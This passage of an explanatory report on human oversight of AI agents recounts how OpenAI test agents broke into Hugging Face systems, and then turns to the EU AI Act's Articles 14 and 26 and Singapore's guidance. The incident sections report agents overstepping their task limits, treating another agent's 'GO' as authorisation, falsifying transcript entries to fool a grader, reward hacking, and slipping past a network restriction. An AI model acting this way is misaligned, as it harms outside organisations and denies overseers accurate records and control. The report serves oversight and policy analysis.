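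METR's evidence shows that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, which contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to reach anyone.

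The agents did ask each other for permission. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first complied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorisation. Asking before acting does not make an agent safer if it accepts an answer from anyone. The secretary agent's leader would have avoided this problem by stating in the agenda who may authorise what.

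### A record that nobody was reading

OpenAI had detailed records of the agents' activity. METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and from a copy of the main message board. It estimates that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on that board in the week of the attack.

Before the attack, OpenAI used software to monitor the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. It didn't run these monitors on the hacking tests, where it probably needed them most because most other safeguards were switched off.

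No person could have read the transcripts as they were produced, because many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for them. The model made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it was misleading them.

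METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, misreporting a command or its result. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents apparently wanted to fool the grader, not people. More skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot. The agents were much more open in their reasoning, which they didn't seem to expect the grader to read, so investigators could use it to check the agents' actions.

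### How long it took to find out

Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI and shut the agents out two days after the first extraction, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but took nine days to link the agents to the attack. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw an agent using a message board.

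OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents hadn't also attacked its own network, since that attack set off the alert on July 19. OpenAI made the connection only when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials found in the agents' files. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had by then reported the intrusion to the police, although its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

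Two other cases from 2026 suggest that such delays are not unusual. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. This gap isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's nine days, because a company may discover an incident some time before announcing it.

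In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. This kind of access can be harder to notice than the attack on Hugging Face, because an agent that only reads files may cause no outage and can look like an ordinary user. The portal's operator may not know that the visitor was an agent, and the agent's developer may not know that the files were private unless someone checks what the agent opened.

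METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have access to the models and their training data.

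### Monitoring the reasoning and the sequence of actions

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its newer Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The monitors examine the agent's reasoning, its individual actions and the sequence of those actions.

As with the secretary agent's refusals, each step can look harmless by itself. Creating a folder in a package service and reading a public dataset are both ordinary. It is more worrying if an agent reads another agent's note in that folder, searches the dataset for passwords and then tries one on an outside company's website. A monitor that follows one agent at a time could also miss what 1,200 agents are doing together. OpenAI plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate tests a trigger for escalation.

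The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the rule had applied on July 19, OpenAI would have paused the tests by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets, unless responders had cleared the alert. OpenAI is also working on shutting tests down automatically if nobody responds.

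OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may be worse at recognising the next one. It also doesn't give a false-alarm rate with this estimate. If it ran 20,000 agents and the monitors wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would get 20 false alarms and, at 30 minutes each, spend ten hours on them. That many false alarms could also cause approval fatigue.

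OpenAI is also making more use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent stuck on one of the 198 unsolved tasks could then earn reward for one of these responses instead of looking for a way around the task.

### Pausing training and withholding a model

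Scores had also shaped the agents' behaviour before the test began. In reinforcement learning, a model repeats what earns it a reward. In one training task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no function for this. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the timestamp that way and received the reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. A developer that rewards only the result can unintentionally teach an agent to ignore limits.

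Stopping one agent doesn't solve this, because the next one will have learned the same behavior. In August, OpenAI therefore paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. People over the loop decide whether a model should continue training or be released.

On September 20, despite the earlier pause, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about scope and honesty. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it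 was authorised to do.

Withholding a release for that reason means judging a model by its behavior as well as its ability. But withholding a release protects only the public, and it can't prevent harm during internal testing. The model behind the July attack did its damage at that stage and was never meant for release.

### Better containment or better judgement?

One reading of the incident is that OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to try to break into things, so the developer has to keep it from reaching real systems. If the sandbox had contained the agents, Hugging Face would have been safe whatever they tried to do. OpenAI has since cut high-risk tests off from the internet, added independent layers of isolation and removed the package service from the environment.

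OpenAI could also have kept more of its usual safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers' agents get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But a test with those safeguards on may not show what a model could do without them, so developers will probably keep running some tests that depend heavily on containment.

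The other reading is that the supervisors were judging the wrong thing. The grader looked for a flag, and in early July the responders looked for a fault in a service. Neither checked what the agents were trying to do or what they might damage in the process. This reading explains more of the delay. OpenAI had evidence that its agents were ignoring their limits two weeks before the attack, and fixing one weakness in July kept them off the internet for only a day or two. Even in the last stage there was time to act, since about 19 hours passed between agents sharing Hugging Face credentials and first taking data from its servers.

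Better judgement alone wouldn't have been enough, because a monitor can respond only after an agent has started to act, and on July 19 the agents did a lot in a few hours. The sandbox limits how much harm agents can do before someone notices.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI could have restarted the test with the same agents and grader, which is roughly what happened on July 7. One proposal is to require a safety case before training continues, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. For the July tests, OpenAI would have had to explain why the agents couldn't get out, who would notice if they did, and how quickly that person could stop them. OpenAI could have offered evidence that it had closed the route the agents had used before, but very little evidence that they wouldn't look for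 another.

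## Article 14: human oversight as a legal duty

European law will soon require some companies to make the case that people can oversee an AI system before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans a few uses, places few or no conditions on most others, and sets detailed duties for those it calls high-risk. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or denies people loans among the high-risk uses. An agent that answers a professor's mail or pays a printing firm probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

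The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or has someone develop it, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that sells a hiring tool is a provider, and an employer that buys the tool is a deployer.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which has five paragraphs.

1. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
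2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and especially any risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
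4. The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.
5. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

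The second paragraph of Article 14 makes reducing risk, rather than ensuring correctness, the purpose of oversight. A hiring agent that rejects everyone over 50 and then finds an excellent engineer has done what the employer wanted but violated the older applicants' rights. An overseer who checks only whether the engineer is good isn't doing the job Article 14 describes.

The abilities in the fourth paragraph overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective supervisor. Understanding and interpreting the system are forms of epistemic access, and overriding and stopping it require causal power. The paragraph gives less attention to self-control, another of the conditions. A recruiter can know that she relies too much on a ranking and still do it at the end of a long day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is hard to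 enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes that lie in design and context. For example, a provider can warn the recruiter about automation bias but doesn't control her workload.

### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

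McClune (2026) complains in the opinion column *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. This is partly unfair, since Article 26 leaves the choice of overseer to the deployer and lists what the overseer needs. But the article doesn't specify how much time the overseer should have for each case, or whether a manager may rate her lower for overruling the system too often.

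### When the duties start

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

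A system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. This could matter a great deal for agents, because a provider may replace the underlying model several times a year, and it isn't clear when a replacement would count as a significant change.

Companies have little official guidance on how to comply. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An EU document published on IPEX, a site where parliaments exchange information, lists further guidelines in preparation, including some on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers.

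European standards bodies are also writing technical standards. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. In May, the law blog Data Protection Report reported that three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment and that most of the others were still in preparation. None of the three is mainly about human oversight.

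### A hiring agent under Article 14

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job. An agent reads them, ranks the applicants, invites 60 to interviews and emails rejections to the other 340, while a recruiter supervises.

According to Nance and Evans in *Is My Use Case a High-Risk AI System?*, ranking candidates is a high-risk use, but tools that only schedule interviews or extract data from CVs may be exempt. The employer can't avoid the duties by splitting the agent into a ranking tool and a scheduling tool. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the draft guidelines assess linked agents as one system when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either. Nance and Evans warn that an employer that builds the agent itself can become the provider and take on the provider's duties too.

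The table applies the fourth paragraph of Article 14 to this agent. The remedies are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| The recruiter must be able to | Why this is hard | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understand the agent and notice anomalies | Each rejection has a plausible reason, and bias shows only across many | Comparing rejection rates between groups |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She sees the ranking before she reads the CV | Reading some CVs without the ranking |
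| Interpret the output | Scores of 71 and 68 don't show what made the difference | Changing one fact in a CV and running it again |
| Override or reverse a decision | The agent has already sent the rejection | Holding rejections for two days |
| Stop the agent in a safe state | Some applicants have had an answer and others are waiting | Keeping applications open and extending deadlines |

At three minutes each, reading all 400 applications would take the recruiter 20 hours. Reading only the 60 recommended ones would take three hours, but then she would never see anyone the agent had wrongly rejected.

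She could read a sample of the rejections instead. Suppose 17 of the 340 are wrong. If she reads 40 at random, she has an 89% chance of seeing at least one of them, but on average she will see only two. Sampling can reveal that the agent has a problem if she recognises the mistakes. It doesn't help the other 15 applicants unless she finds the cause and has the agent's decisions reconsidered.

Comparing groups might show that the agent invited 40 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women. This difference is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants' qualifications may differ. For disability or ethnicity, the employer may have no data to compare.

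A recruiter who asks the agent why it preferred one applicant may not learn the real reason. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The report also points to Article 86 of the Act, which gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of its main elements. The employer may therefore have to explain a rejection that its own recruiter can't interpret.

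### Can rules set in advance count as oversight?

An employer might prefer to work over the loop by giving the agent rules in advance, such as never to reject anyone for a career break and to pass unusual cases to the recruiter. Baum and colleagues argue that such rules are compatible with Article 14 and may be necessary for agents. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so if watching an agent's actions isn't effective enough, the provider has to make another form of oversight possible.

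The paper matches its proposal to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Records that people can compare with the rules help them understand and monitor the agent. Rules that include reasons make the agent's actions easier to interpret. Being able to revise the rules, together with outside controls that block an action or hand it to a person, helps people override or stop the agent.

The article's wording also supports a good reply. It requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", but the employer writes its rules beforehand. Overseers must also be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and someone who wrote a rule in March hasn't made a decision about an applicant who writes in June. On this reading, advance rules are part of design or risk management, which the Act covers separately, and they can't replace a person who can step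 in.

Baum and colleagues have a partial answer. They treat writing instructions as the first phase of an agent's operation, because each task starts with someone telling a deployed agent what to do. They also propose escalation conditions that bring a person back during the work. But the agent escalates only the situations that the rules describe, and Article 14's phrase "any particular situation" has no such limit. The recruiter needs a way to find and reverse a rejection that the agent did not escalate.

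The critics' reading can also go too far, because Article 14 requires that overseers be *enabled* to override the system, not that they review every decision. The fifth paragraph does require people to confirm each result, but only for remote biometric identification. The legislators could have extended that requirement to hiring if they had wanted to.

Advance rules alone therefore probably don't satisfy Article 14, but they may well do so when combined with a readable record, a working override and a recruiter who has time to use both. Baum and colleagues leave the legality of any particular arrangement to case-by-case judgment, because the measures must match the risks, autonomy and context. Their comparison with the article doesn't cover automation bias, though a recruiter can rely too much on a weekly summary of the agent's decisions, just as she can on a ranking.

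It is also unclear who has to write the rules. Article 14 is addressed to providers, but Baum and colleagues think that writing the rules could be one of the deployer's duties under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can accept and follow them. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and it is not yet clear whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as a substantial modification. If it could, deployers that take the care to write such rules might take on more legal duties than those that don't.

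### Can people do what the law requires?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) raises a more basic objection. It reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human overseer creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

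An invented example shows how the second flaw can make outcomes worse. Staff at a benefits agency wrongly refuse 5% of claims, and an algorithm would wrongly refuse 10%. The agency adopts the algorithm because it expects reviewers to catch 80% of the mistakes, which would reduce the rate to 2%. If the reviewers do only as well as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate will be 8.6%. The agency would have rejected the algorithm if it had known that the rate would be higher than its staff's 5%.

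Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For a hiring agent, the evidence could come from planting unjustified rejections among the real ones and checking whether reviewers catch them, a test that would also suit Utah's physicians.

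One reply is that Article 14 already contains part of this proposal. It requires effective oversight, and the provider must assess and declare that its system complies before selling it. Whether this amounts to a real burden of proof will depend largely on the standards. If a stop button and a training manual are enough to comply, Green's fears would be confirmed. A standard that required trials with people like those who will oversee the system would meet much of his demand for evidence, but it still wouldn't give the public a say in whether to use the system. Green's proposal is also meant for government, and private employers have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

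Another reply is to accept that individual overseers are unreliable and try to design around them. Johann Laux, one of Baum's co-authors, took this approach in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024). The two-person rule for biometric matches is a simple example. If each person misses half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only a quarter get past both. But two people who trust the same confidence score will often make the same mistake.

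Once a system is in use, even a weak overseer is better than none, because she catches some errors and gives rejected applicants somebody to appeal to. But Green argues that the agency may have adopted the system because she would be there to oversee it. His burden of proof would delay some useful systems, though a trial with planted errors is a fairly small burden compared with months of wrongful refusals.

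### Singapore's approach

Singapore relies on guidance instead of a general AI law. In May 2026 it convened the meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. In Principle 10, on human oversight, Bengio and colleagues assume that people can't approve each action in a long chain, so they recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

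Under the principle, the employer could combine several methods of oversight. The recruiter could approve job offers before they go out, monitor the agent as it contacts applicants, and review each day's rejections as a batch, sorted by reason. Another AI system could flag rejections that look inconsistent for her. Developers are supposed to build agents that can pause and ask, and deployers choose the mix of methods. When an agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain.

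Bengio and colleagues would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have performed reliably. Utah's three stages of physician review are an early attempt to make this idea public policy. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risk and autonomy, but it sets out no such progression. A good record might justify lighter oversight by showing that the risk is low, but more autonomy could also require stronger measures. The hiring agent would remain in the high-risk category even with a good record, because the classification depends on the agent's intended purpose.

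Principle 10 gives no figures for how good or how long a record has to be. What the record measures also matters, because if recruiters agreed with 2,000 of the agent's rejections, the agent may simply share their prejudices. A record may not predict how the next version of the model will behave, and an agent that learns from its work can change even without a new version. A cautious developer would restore some approval requirements after each major update and relax them again as results came in.

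Principle 8, on interruption, is more specific than Article 14 about stop buttons. The controls should work outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't interfere with them, and they should include milder steps than shutdown, such as slowing or pausing. Whoever controls the agent's environment should also reverse the agent's effects where necessary. For the hiring agent, this would mean switching it off and writing to the applicants it had wrongly rejected.

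The government's own framework for agents comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and digital technology in Singapore. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the framework asks organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, with four kinds of trigger:

- high-stakes decisions, such as a final rejection,
- irreversible actions, such as sending an applicant's medical details to an outside firm,
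- unusual behaviour, such as the agent suddenly rejecting twice as many people as the day before,
- limits that the user has set, such as never contacting an applicant's current employer.

These triggers are much easier to implement in software than the general abilities in Article 14. A provider could use them to help meet the European duty, but would still have to let the recruiter override decisions that set off none of them.

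In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions. The guidelines cover AI agents and would make the board and senior management responsible for managing AI risk. They say institutions should have controls in proportion to the risk, including human oversight.

These texts differ greatly in legal force.

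| Text | Who it addresses | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Binding from the same dates |
| Commission guidelines | Companies and authorities | Not binding |
| European technical standards | Mainly providers | Voluntary, but following them can create a presumption of compliance |
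| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Researchers, developers, deployers and policymakers | None |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that build or use agents | Voluntary |
| Monetary Authority's proposed guidelines | Financial institutions | Not law, but the regulator can consider how well an institution follows its guidelines |

For a bank, the Monetary Authority's guidelines may differ less from a law than the table suggests, because the authority supervises banks continuously and can ask how they control their agents. A hiring company in Singapore faces less pressure of this kind, though ordinary law still applies to what its agent does. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues state that their controls for agents address compromise, misuse and malfunction, but not agents that work exactly as engineered while pursuing the wrong goals. A regulator cannot fill that gap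 by adopting the Consensus.

A company in Singapore that sells its hiring agent to employers in Germany will have to meet Article 14 from December 2027, whatever guidance it follows at home.
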